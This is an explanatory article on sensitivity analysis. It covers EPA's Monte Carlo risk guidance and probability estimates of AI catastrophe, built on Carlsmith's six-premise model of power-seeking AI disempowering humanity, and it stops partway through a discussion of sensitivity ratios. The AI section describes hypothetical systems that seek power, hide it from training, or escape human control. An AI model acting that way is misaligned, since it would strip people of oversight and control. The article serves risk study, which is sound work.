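# Sensitivity Analysis for Regulatory Monte Carlo Models and for Estimates of AI Catastrophe

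## What does EPA expect a sensitivity analysis of a Monte Carlo model to contain?

Sensitivity analysis systematically tests how a model's output depends on its inputs, on the probability distributions behind those inputs, and on the model's structure. People use it mostly when they cannot check the output directly. Regulators cannot measure what every worker at a contaminated site swallows over thirty years, so they calculate the exposure from a dozen or so inputs, several of them rough. Some forecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in a comparable way, though with far less data. They break the event into steps, judge a probability for each, and multiply the probabilities. In both cases, readers need to know which input the result depends on most.

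The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had written expectations for the sensitivity analysis of Monte Carlo models since 1997. A Monte Carlo analysis runs a model many times, with inputs drawn at random from distributions, to obtain a distribution of the output.

### The hazard index example

Appendix A of that guidance, EPA's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), shows how the technique works with a small invented case. Adults at a workplace take in one chemical by drinking tap water and swallowing soil. EPA adds the two intakes, converts them into an average daily dose per kilogram of body weight, and divides by the reference dose, the benchmark daily dose for health effects other than cancer. The result is the hazard index (HI). An HI above 1 means the dose exceeds the benchmark.

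```
HI = [(C_w × I_w × AF_w) + (C_s × I_s × AF_s)] × EF × ED / (BW × AT × RfD)
```

| Input | Central value | High-end value | Distribution | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in water, C_w | 40 | 40 | none (fixed) | mg/L |
| Tap water intake, I_w | 1.3 | 2.0 | lognormal, mean 1.3, standard deviation 0.75 | L/day |
| Fraction absorbed from water, AF_w | 0.30 | 0.50 | beta (2.0, 3.0) | none |
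| Concentration in soil, C_s | 90 | 90 | none (fixed) | mg/kg |
| Soil intake, I_s | 0.05 | 0.10 | uniform, 0 to 0.13 | kg/day |
| Fraction absorbed from soil, AF_s | 0.10 | 0.30 | beta (1.22, 4.89) | none |
| Exposure frequency, EF | 250 | 350 | triangular, 180 to 350, peak at 250 | days/year |
| Exposure duration, ED | 1 | 7 | empirical, 0 to 30, median 0.61 | years |
| Body weight, BW | 75 | 75 | lognormal, mean 74.6, standard deviation 12.2 | kg |
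| Averaging time, AT | 365 | 2,555 | ED × 365 | days |
| Reference dose, RfD | 0.5 | 0.5 | none (fixed) | mg/kg per day |

The two columns of single values are for the older method of assessing risk, which EPA calls the point estimate approach. The assessor calculates the hazard index twice, once with central values for a typical worker and once with high-end values for the highest exposure reasonably expected at the site. The assessor can't tell from either result how many workers have a higher hazard index.

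A Monte Carlo analysis uses the input distributions in the fourth column, which specify the values each input can take and how probable each range of values is. The lognormal distribution for water intake never falls below zero and allows for a few people who drink far more than most. A beta distribution stays between 0 and 1, as a fraction must, and a uniform distribution treats every value in its range as equally likely. The computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the hazard index and stores it. The first draw might be a person of 72 kg who drinks 1 liter a day and absorbs 40% of the chemical in it, swallows 0.05 kg of soil and absorbs 20% of the chemical in that, and spends 250 days a year at the site, which gives an index of 0.32. The next might be a person of 65 kg who drinks 3 liters, absorbs 60%, swallows 0.10 kg of soil, absorbs 10% from it and is there for 300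 days, which gives 1.84. EPA did this 5,000 times, drawing each input independently of the others. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which ensures that the ends of each distribution are sampled in proportion to their probability. The stored results form the output distribution, which gives the median, the 95th percentile and the proportion of results above 1. EPA suggests picturing each draw as one person and the whole set as a population, but cautions that these people are virtual and don't correspond to anyone in particular.

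Averaging time is exposure duration (ED) in days, so ED appears in the numerator and denominator of the equation and cancels. Varying ED therefore does not change the hazard index.

EPA's printed figures for this example are not all consistent. With the high-end inputs above, water contributes 1.02 and soil 0.07, for a total of 1.09. EPA prints 0.15 for soil and 1.17 for the total, which would fit a soil concentration of 200 mg/kg rather than 90. EPA also writes that the total exceeds 1.0 for both sets of point estimates, but its own table gives 0.30 for the central set. The unit of soil intake changes too, from kilograms a day in the table of inputs to grams a day in a later table of results. The equation needs kilograms to produce results close to EPA's, but 0.10 kg a day is an implausible amount of soil for a worker to swallow. In grams, the soil contribution would be a thousand times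 smaller. Tap water dominates the index on any of these readings, so the example still works as a demonstration, although the errors affect the second digit of several results.

### Variability and uncertainty

The 5,000 results in the hazard index example differ because the input distributions describe differences between workers, such as how much they weigh and how much they drink. EPA calls this variability, meaning real differences between people, places or times. More study can describe variability better but does not remove it. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity or about the model, and more study may reduce it.

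EPA classifies uncertainty by its source. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of an input, model uncertainty is about the form of the equations, and scenario uncertainty is about the description of the situation, such as whether the assessor has left out a route of exposure. The last two overlap with what other writers call structural uncertainty, which is doubt about which steps, routes and equations the model should contain.

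Variability and uncertainty are easy to confuse, partly because a distribution looks the same whichever it represents. EPA's example is a survey of how long workers spend indoors. A distribution fitted to the survey describes variability among workers. The average time indoors is a single number that the survey estimates only roughly, so a distribution for that average describes uncertainty. In the hazard index example, the concentrations in water and soil are uncertain, but EPA fixed each at a single value. If the true concentration in the tap water were double the assumed 40 mg/L, the index of nearly every worker would almost double, and the assessor could not learn of this possibility from the output distribution.

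The distinction matters for sensitivity analysis because variability and uncertainty can come from different inputs. EPA notes that adult tap water intake may contribute a great deal to the variability in risk but little to the uncertainty, because good surveys exist. The concentration term may do the reverse. A list of the most influential inputs is therefore ambiguous unless the analyst specifies whether they contribute to variability or uncertainty.

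To separate variability from uncertainty, EPA recommends a two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis for complex cases. An outer loop draws values for the uncertain quantities, such as the true mean concentration in soil, and for each draw an inner loop simulates a population of differing people. In one illustration, more than half of the uncertainty about the 95th percentile of risk came from the mean soil concentration, so the obvious remedy was to take more soil samples. With 25 samples, the 90% interval for the 95th percentile ran from 1 to 22 in a million. With 50, assuming the new samples had the same mean and spread as the old, it ran from 1.2 to 9.5 in a million. This brought the upper end below a level of concern of 10 in a million, which no amount of extra data on body weight would have done.

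### Conditions and advice

EPA set out its general expectations in two 1997 documents. The *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment*, which Deputy Administrator Fred Hansen signed on May 15, 1997, sets eight conditions for accepting an assessment submitted to the agency. The attached *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* gives sixteen principles of good practice that grew out of an expert workshop in May 1996.

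The third condition covers sensitivity analysis. The report must present and discuss the results of sensitivity analyses, and the assessor should apply probabilistic techniques to the chemicals, routes and factors that sensitivity analysis or other basic requirements of the assessment show to be important. Several other conditions are also relevant. The second, for example, calls for documentation of every assumption that significantly affects the results, and an assessor would probably need to test some assumptions first to identify them. The principles then cover what to test.

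| Subject | Condition of acceptance | Advice in the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity results | Present and discuss them (condition 3) | Run preliminary tests of model structures, exposure routes, inputs and assumptions (principle 1) |
| Inputs that get a distribution | Choose those of importance (condition 3) | Leave minor inputs as single values, name them and explain why (principles 1 and 2) |
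| Shape of distributions | Explain and justify the choice (condition 5) | For important inputs, test whether another shape changes the findings (principles 1 and 3) |
| Dependence between inputs | Discuss moderate to strong correlations, account for them, and report their effect on the output (condition 4) | Where data are missing, try a range of assumed dependencies (principle 14) |
| Model structure | Document the models used (condition 2) | Compare plausible alternative models, in the middle of the output distribution and in its tails (principle 1) |
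| Random noise in the simulation | Present and discuss numerical stability (condition 6) | Run more draws than seem necessary, and repeat the simulation (principle 9) |

Under the first principle, which matters most, EPA wants the preliminary tests done early, as a series of "what if" runs, because the results guide where later effort goes. In the hazard index example, an assessor might ask what happens if workers also breathe the chemical in (structure), whether the soil route is worth keeping (pathway), whether a gamma distribution for water intake gives a different 95th percentile from the lognormal (distributional form), and whether heavier people drink more (dependence, meaning that knowing one input changes what to expect of another). For an important input with few data, EPA advises using the widest family of distributions consistent with what is known. Dependence deserves most attention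 among the most sensitive inputs and when the decision is based on the upper end of the output, because outputs in that range require several inputs to be high at once. EPA covers distributions based on expert judgment separately, in the sixth principle.

Under the second principle, an assessor may replace an input's distribution with a single value once a systematic test has shown that the input contributes little. But EPA says assessors should take "great care" not to eliminate inputs too early, should name every input they have dropped and discuss the reasons thoroughly, and should keep reviewing the fixed values so that nobody mistakes them for constants. These precautions matter because a fixed input contributes nothing to the spread of the output. It will score zero in any later ranking that measures influence by spread, and a careless reader will take that score as evidence that the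 input doesn't matter. EPA makes this point about the concentrations in its own example.

The condition on numerical stability affects all the comparisons above. Two runs of the same model with the same inputs give slightly different answers because the random draws differ. In EPA's example, 5,000 draws keep the median stable to within 1%, but the 95th percentile still varies by more than that. If an assessor swaps one distribution for another and the 95th percentile shifts by 2%, the shift may be noise.

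EPA advises assessors to compare alternative models and try other distributional shapes, but none of its conditions mentions either. An assessor could therefore submit one chart ranking the inputs, discuss it in a paragraph, and claim to have met the third condition to the letter. A reviewer could fairly reply that EPA refers readers from that condition to principles 1 and 2, where the wider tests appear, and in the policy calls the attachment the fuller explanation of the conditions. The glossary of the 1997 principles also supports both readings. It first defines sensitivity analysis narrowly, as a ranking of input assumptions by their contribution to the variability or uncertainty of the output. EPA then adds that in a broader sense sensitivity can refer to how conclusions change when models, data or assumptions change, which includes tests of structure.

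### No single measure and no cut-off

EPA has never told assessors which statistic to use. In its 1997 glossary, EPA reports that two measures had proved useful. The partial rank correlation coefficient relates the rank of one input to the rank of the output after allowing for the other inputs, and the standardized rank regression coefficient comes from fitting the ranked output to all the ranked inputs at once. EPA also recommends scatter plots of the output against each input, especially when the relationship is nonlinear. For simple models or a first screening, a plain sensitivity index may be enough. EPA warns that sensitivity analysis is harder when the model is nonlinear, when an input raises the output over part of its range and lowers it over another, or when inputs span several orders of magnitude.

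By 2001 EPA had expanded the list and arranged it by level of effort. The Superfund guidance divides the work into tiers. An assessor begins with point estimates, moves to a Monte Carlo analysis only if it would benefit the decision, and uses a two-dimensional one only in hard cases. EPA wants sensitivity analysis in every tier.

The first-tier methods need only a calculator. The assessor can compute each route's share of the total, look at the equation to see which inputs multiply and which cancel, and work out sensitivity ratios, the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in one input. Weighting a ratio by how much its input varies gives a sensitivity score. The second-tier methods, which use the stored draws, are scatter plots, ordinary and rank correlations, and multiple regression. EPA ran most of these on the hazard index example and got different rankings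 of the inputs. This is much of why EPA advises that no single approach will be best for every model and that applying several often makes sense. The report should contain enough detail for a third party to repeat whichever analysis the assessor chooses.

In the second tier, EPA also suggests sorting the results and repeating the sensitivity analysis on the top tenth alone. Superfund decisions rest on people with high exposure, between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of risk, and the inputs that put a person in that group may not be the ones that explain the differences among everybody else. In the hazard index example, the inputs ranked in the same order both times, but the order might change if the inputs were strongly skewed.

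EPA's appendix contains no metric or rule of thumb for deciding whether an input strongly affects the output, so assessors must judge case by case. A table of methods does say that an exposure route contributing a very small percentage of total risk, "e.g., < 5%", might be minor, but that figure is only an example and applies to routes, not single inputs. EPA also says it can be prudent to keep distributions for inputs that the sensitivity analysis finds unimportant, because several small sources of variability may add up to something that is not small, and because members of the public may distrust an assessment from which distributions have been removed. Two competent assessors with the same model can therefore draw the line in different places. Assessors have to report their reasons, which guards against arbitrary choices, but readers need to examine those reasons.

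### Legal weight, and standing in 2026

None of these documents is law. EPA states in the policy that it does not establish or affect legal rights or obligations, that it sets no binding norm, and that variations in how the agency applies it are not a legitimate basis for delaying an EPA decision. The Superfund guidance has a similar disclaimer, which states that it cannot impose binding requirements on EPA, the states or regulated companies, and that officials may depart from it case by case. EPA also softened the wording slightly, from conditions "to be satisfied" in 1997 to conditions with which an assessment "should generally comply" in 2001. A "condition of acceptance" is therefore something a submission needs to get a fair hearing from EPA's reviewers. The policy also commits EPA not to reject an assessment merely because it uses Monte Carlo methods.

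The policy also limits what a sensitivity analysis can find. For human health, EPA excluded dose-response evaluation, the step that relates a dose to its effect on the body, until it had studied that use of probabilistic methods further. The exclusion does not apply to ecological assessments. The Superfund guidance accordingly has assessors of human health enter toxicity as a single value, which is why the reference dose in the hazard index example is fixed at 0.5. Halving it would double every worker's hazard index. An assessor can calculate that effect by hand, but the Monte Carlo output will not show it.

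As far as EPA's website shows, the agency has added to these documents without replacing them. In July 2014 EPA published a white paper, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies*, on how it can use such methods to deal with uncertainty about data, models and scenarios. EPA's web pages for the 2001 *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* (last updated in September 2025) and the 1997 *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (last updated in August 2024) still offer the documents and give no notice of a successor. The policy was also online in May 2026, with the white paper listed as related information. A document's presence on a website is only modest evidence of how reviewers work today, and methods have changed considerably since 2001. EPA issued the 1997 principles as a minimum and wrote that it did not intend them to prevent scientifically defensible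 improvements.

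## How is a probability of AI catastrophe built up from several steps?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps. Others have mostly kept his steps and changed the probabilities. Alex Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, searched two online forums for models of AI catastrophe with a probability for every step and found eleven: Carlsmith's own and ten reviews that kept its structure.

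### The six premises

The catastrophe here is that, by 2070, AI systems that people have lost control of permanently take power from nearly all of humanity, drastically lowering the value of the future humanity could have had. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and model fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

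| Premise | In plain words | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
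| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each percentage after the first is conditional: Carlsmith supposes that the earlier premises are true and then asks how likely the next one is. With a vertical bar for "given", the calculation is:

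```
P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1,2) × P(4 | 1-3) × P(5 | 1-4) × P(6 | 1-5)
               = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95
               = 0.051
```

The first line holds for any six events, however closely they are connected, as long as each factor is conditional on the earlier events. Using an unconditional probability by mistake can change the answer a lot. In Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, premise 5 has a probability of 40% if the first four hold, but only about 5.4% without that assumption, because the first four might fail. A forecaster who used 5.4% as the fifth factor would count the first four premises twice and get 0.7% instead of 5.1%.

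An appendix to the report allows a rough check of how much the conditions matter. In it, Carlsmith condenses the argument to three premises and no longer assumes strong incentives. His probability for alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 35%, because he expects that fewer faulty systems would look attractive to deploy without those incentives. Given his 80% probability of strong incentives, the two figures are consistent only if the probability of alignment difficulty is about 15% when incentives are weak (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35).

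Most of his argument concerns the middle premises. On premise 3, he expects perfectly aligned systems to be very difficult to build, but thinks developers might remove most of the power-seeking that would show up in practice, and that testing would expose many faulty systems before deployment. He rates premise 4 higher because, if premises 2 and 3 hold, developers are probably building systems that are dangerous and tempting to use. People might still learn of the danger in time from smaller accidents. He gives premise 5 a probability of 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is much less severe than the end of human control. The first premise rests on his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he writes that he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

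In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which judgments changed. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% would bring the estimate above 10%, but so would many other combinations of changes. He had also described the original figure as unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Some critics object to multiplying steps at all.

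### How far people disagree

Twelve reviewers of the report and a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, also gave probabilities. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization that employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for the superforecasters' review. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform. Their figures below are medians of their last forecasts, as of May 2023. All entries are percentages.

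| | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall, as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
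| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for premises 4–6 together | – | – | >77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | <1 | <0.1 | <0.001 |
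| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

The highest overall figure is more than three million times the lowest. Most of that difference comes from Thorstad's answers to premises 3 and 5. He wanted a more positive argument for the claim that capable systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. Replacing both answers with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total to about 0.7%. Anonymous 2's review is harder to interpret because it is ambiguous about premise 1 and the reviewer may have misread premise 6.

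People can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both estimated 2%. Wallace thought people were unlikely to build APS systems by 2070, but that serious failures were almost certain if they did. Anonymous 1 thought people were very likely to build such systems, but expected them to learn from early warnings in time to prevent serious failures. News that APS systems were close would raise Wallace's estimate sharply and barely change Anonymous 1's, a difference that the totals don't show.

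The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, and the last three a much lower one. Multiplying their medians gives 42% for premises 1 to 3, twice his 21%, and 0.5% for premises 4 to 6, compared with his 25%. Part of the difference concerns how bad a future under such systems would be (premise 6), and a good forecasting record is little help in judging that. Wording may also matter, since the same superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 a probability of only 40%, half of what they gave premise 1. AGI and the systems in premise 1 are defined differently, but perhaps not differently enough to justify the gap.

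The last column does not always match the product of the others. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he stated 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall answer was 1%. Some discrepancy is expected for a group, because the median for each premise can come from a different person. That reason does not apply to Kokotajlo's individual estimate. He worried that splitting an argument into many stages lowers the final probability, so he may have trusted his direct judgment more than the product.

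Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, of whom 14 described themselves as fully or marginally expert. Respondents had to assume that someone invents AGI, so the survey omits Carlsmith's timelines premise. It also omits his 2070 deadline and adds a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately direct an AGI to do something catastrophic.

| Step, given the steps above it | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
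|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build, at first, than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately tasks AGI with catastrophic actions | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets high-impact inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows to permanent disempowerment of roughly all humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
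| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the averages above** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Average of direct answers on the whole event** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Both products are well above Carlsmith's 5.1%. The change of question explains only some of the difference, since dropping his timelines premise would raise his figure only to 7.9%. The respondents were also interested enough in AI risk to answer a survey about it, and Bates suspects that many of the experts became experts because they were worried about AI.

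Bates interprets the rough agreement between the products and the direct answers as a sign that respondents were consistent. That seems fair for the group as a whole, but if people who gave high answers on one step also gave high answers on others, the average of all respondents' individual products would be larger than 18.7%. Bates also attributes almost all of the difference between experts and the full group to the disempowerment step. But replacing the full group's figure for that step with the experts' 75.9% raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half the distance to the experts' 29.6%.

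Bates acknowledges weaknesses in the survey. Respondents understood "alignment" differently, and only some of them allowed for another catastrophe coming first, which probably makes the averages slightly too high. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that the later calculations would work. All the figures in both tables date from 2021 to 2023, and the answers about timelines in particular could be quite different today.

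### From six numbers to a Monte Carlo model

Carlsmith's calculation gives one result because each input is a single number. An analyst can turn it into a Monte Carlo model by replacing each probability with a distribution over its possible values, called a second-order distribution. The probability of premise 3 might then range from 10% to 75%, with values near 40% the most likely.

One draw for the six premises might be 72%, 85%, 30%, 60%, 35% and 99%, which multiply to 3.8%. The next might be 55%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 55% and 97%, which multiply to 12.7%. After several thousand draws, the products form a distribution over the probability of catastrophe. Each draw gives a probability of catastrophe, not a simulated outcome, so the fraction of draws above 10% is the model's probability that the risk is above 10%. An analyst who needs a single probability of catastrophe can average the products,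 because a 50% chance that the risk is 2% and a 50% chance that it is 10% give an overall risk of 6%.

Carlsmith got a probability of about 1% with low estimates for the premises and about 40% with high estimates. When he sampled from ranges instead, the interval narrowed a little, as one would expect because the draws are rarely all low or all high, but he cautioned that this method missed some of the correlations between premises.

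### What the spread can mean

A spread around 40% for premise 3 might describe one person's lack of confidence in that number, which is odd because the 40% already expresses doubt about the premise. Carlsmith touches on this problem in a footnote about defining existential catastrophe. It sounds confused for someone to say they are 50% confident that their own confidence exceeds 90%, but they could sensibly be 50% confident that it would exceed 90% after six more months of thought. On this reading, the distribution describes where a person's estimate might end up after more work. Its mean should equal their present estimate, because anyone who expects their estimate to rise on average should raise it now. Its width shows how easily new evidence could change their mind.

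The spread can also describe disagreement between people. Bates used the survey in this way, with a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied in 2018 to the number of civilizations in the galaxy. For each step, a run picks a new respondent at random and uses that person's answer. Bates did 5,000 runs and reported a headline risk of 1.6%. Many of the combined forecasts match no respondent's own. One might join Kokotajlo's view of alignment to Thorstad's view of disempowerment, a pair that neither man would accept. The spread also depends on who took part, and like-minded respondents could produce a narrow distribution around a wrong answer.

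Finally, the spread might represent uncertainty about a fact that someone could discover. For example, ordinary training methods might reliably remove power-seeking, or they might mostly teach systems to hide it. A forecaster who knew which was true might put premise 3 at 10% or at 85%, and 40% is a compromise for someone who doesn't know. This reading makes research attractive, since an experiment might reveal which case holds. Bates describes the simulated results as possible worlds with low or high risk, which suggests this reading. But the inputs were differences of opinion. If two people disagree because one is more pessimistic by temperament, their disagreement doesn't correspond to two possible worlds that an experiment could tell apart.

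EPA's inputs are easier to check against data than the six premises are. The lognormal distribution for tap water intake describes how much people drink, so a further survey could show it to be wrong. Where EPA represented uncertainty about the mean soil concentration, it could state how many samples would narrow the result. No comparable data exist for any of the six premises, and people could not collect repeated samples of AI systems disempowering humanity. In EPA's terms, the first and last meanings above are both uncertainty, while disagreement is variability among forecasters. Even a perfect description of that disagreement would leave the risk unknown.

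### Where newer models get their inputs

Some recent Monte Carlo models of AI risk cover more limited harms, for which experts have more evidence. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has modeled criminals and states misusing AI for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For each type of attack, SaferAI estimates how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a success does. It first gathers data for a baseline without AI, using the attack stages in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics and techniques. It then estimates how these values would change if the attacker had an AI model able to solve hacking test problems of a given difficulty. Some of these estimates come from human experts and others from language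 models. SaferAI combines them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached, and a computer samples from it.

Even this approach therefore relies on judgment for many of its numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) attributes this to a lack of historical precedent, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The approach has an advantage over the six-premise model because later evidence about real attacks can replace some of the judgments.

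*A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control* describes an older model, from a project called Wiser Human. Gomez built it as a four-week project for a June 2024 course. The model adds up weighted scores for dangerous capabilities, does the same for protective measures, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference between the totals into a probability, instead of multiplying a chain of steps. The capability ranges come from Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 1.0 models, but Gomez chose the ranges for protective measures and all the weights. Over 10,000 runs, the median risk was about 1 in 60 million for the systems of the time. It rose to 14.5% in a scenario with much stronger capabilities and unchanged protections. The size of that increase depends partly on the steepness of the curve, which Gomez also chose.

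EleutherAI, a research group, uses Monte Carlo sampling in another kind of model, which tracks the growth of cooperative and uncooperative AI labor over time. The uncertain inputs are rates, such as how quickly people detect and correct misbehavior. The group looks at whether uncooperative labor stays below 10%, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary.

### Illustrative distributions for the six premises

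To compare methods of sensitivity analysis on the six-premise model, one needs a definite distribution for each premise. The beta distribution, which EPA used for absorbed fractions, suits probabilities as well. Two parameters, alpha and beta, determine its mean m and its standard deviation:

```
m  = alpha / (alpha + beta)
SD = sqrt[ m × (1 − m) / (alpha + beta + 1) ]
```

The distributions below have Carlsmith's original probabilities as their means, and alpha + beta = 9 throughout.

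| Premise | Mean | Alpha | Beta | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 0.65 | 5.85 | 3.15 | 0.15 |
| 2. Incentives | 0.80 | 7.20 | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 0.40 | 3.60 | 5.40 | 0.15 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 0.65 | 5.85 | 3.15 | 0.15 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.40 | 3.60 | 5.40 | 0.15 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.95 | 8.55 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

These spreads are illustrative assumptions that Carlsmith did not publish and nobody has estimated from data. A sum of 9 is roughly equivalent to having observed nine cases, so about two-thirds of the draws for premise 3 fall between 25% and 55%. This is much narrower than the range of the reviewers' answers, and represents one moderately unsure person better than a divided field. Using the same sum for every premise implies equal confidence in all six, but Carlsmith's comments suggest otherwise. He found some aspects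 of premise 3 much harder to judge than others and had given premise 6 little thought. The standard deviation for premise 6 is smaller only because its mean is so close to 1.

The model also draws the six probabilities independently, which is a separate assumption from making them conditional. The conditional probabilities account for links between the events, such as the effect of strong incentives on what developers deploy. Independence means that errors in the estimates are unrelated, so if Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is too low, his 40% for disempowerment is no more likely to be too low. Because the draws are independent, the average of the simulated products is the product of the six means, which keeps the model's mean at Carlsmith's 5.1%.

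## What do tornado plots and one-at-a-time changes show?

The simplest way to test a model is to change one input at a time, hold the others fixed, and recalculate the output. This needs no distributions, so an analyst can apply it directly to Carlsmith's six probabilities. But the analyst must choose how far to move each input and on what scale to measure the move. In a product of probabilities, those choices largely determine which input looks most important.

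### The sensitivity ratio and the sensitivity score

In the formula for the sensitivity ratio (SR), which economists call elasticity, X1 and X2 are the input before and after the change, and Y1 and Y2 are the corresponding outputs:

```
SR = [(Y2 − Y1) / Y1] / [(X2 − X1) / X1]
```

EPA calculates a local ratio by changing an input slightly, usually by 5%, and a range ratio by moving the input across its whole plausible range. In the hazard index example with high-end inputs, water contributes 1.02 and soil 0.07 to an index of 1.09. Raising water intake by 5%, from 2.0 to 2.1 liters a day, raises the water contribution by 5% and leaves the soil contribution unchanged. The index rises by 4.7%, so the local ratio is 4.7 / 5 = 0.94.

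The ratio takes no account of how much an input varies in reality. The sensitivity score adds this by multiplying the ratio by the input's coefficient of variation (CV), its standard deviation divided by its mean:

```
Score = SR × CV
```

A score of 0.5 means roughly that the output's standard deviation would be half its mean if only this input varied. EPA also allows the range divided by the mean in place of the CV, but that would not work for water intake here because a lognormal distribution has no maximum.

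The table gives the results of raising each input by 5% from its high-end value. The last two columns are the figures EPA printed.

| Input | Ratio | CV | Score | Ratio as printed | Score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure frequency | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Body weight | −0.95 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.89 | −0.14 |
| Water intake | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Fraction absorbed from water | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
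| Soil intake | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Fraction absorbed from soil | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Exposure duration | 0 | 2.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the differences come from the inconsistent soil concentration in the example. The printed ratio for body weight does not match EPA's formula, which gives −0.95, and the printed score for soil intake should be 0.08. Neither error changes which inputs rank highest.

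Exposure frequency has the highest ratio, yet it explains less than 5% of the variance of the hazard index in the Monte Carlo analysis. The hazard index changes in proportion to it, but workers don't differ much in how many days they spend at the site (the mean is 260 and the standard deviation 35). They differ far more in how much water they drink and how much of the chemical they absorb from it, so those two inputs have the highest scores. Exposure duration varies most but cancels out of the equation, so its score is zero. EPA found that the scores rank the inputs in much the same order as the correlations from the full simulation. An assessor who knows the CVs can therefore predict much of that ranking without running the simulation.

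The order of the less influential inputs depends on the size and direction of the change. Because body weight is in the denominator, its ratio is −0.95 for a 5% increase, −0.67 for a 50% increase, and −1.05 for a 5% decrease. An assessor who lowered every input by 5% would find body weight more influential than exposure frequency, while one who raised every input would find it less influential. The order of the scores also changes, with body weight ahead of exposure frequency for 5% increases (0.16 against 0.13, ignoring the sign) and behind it for 50% increases (0.11 against 0.13).

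### Why every factor in a product has the same ratio

The ratio of 1.00 for exposure frequency is a consequence of algebra and has nothing to do with workers. Suppose the output is Y = X × R, where R stands for everything else in the equation and does not contain X. Raise X by a fraction d, so that 5% is d = 0.05:

```
Y1 = X × R
Y2 = X × (1 + d) × R = Y1 × (1 + d)

SR = [(Y2 − Y1) / Y1] / d = d / d = 1
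```

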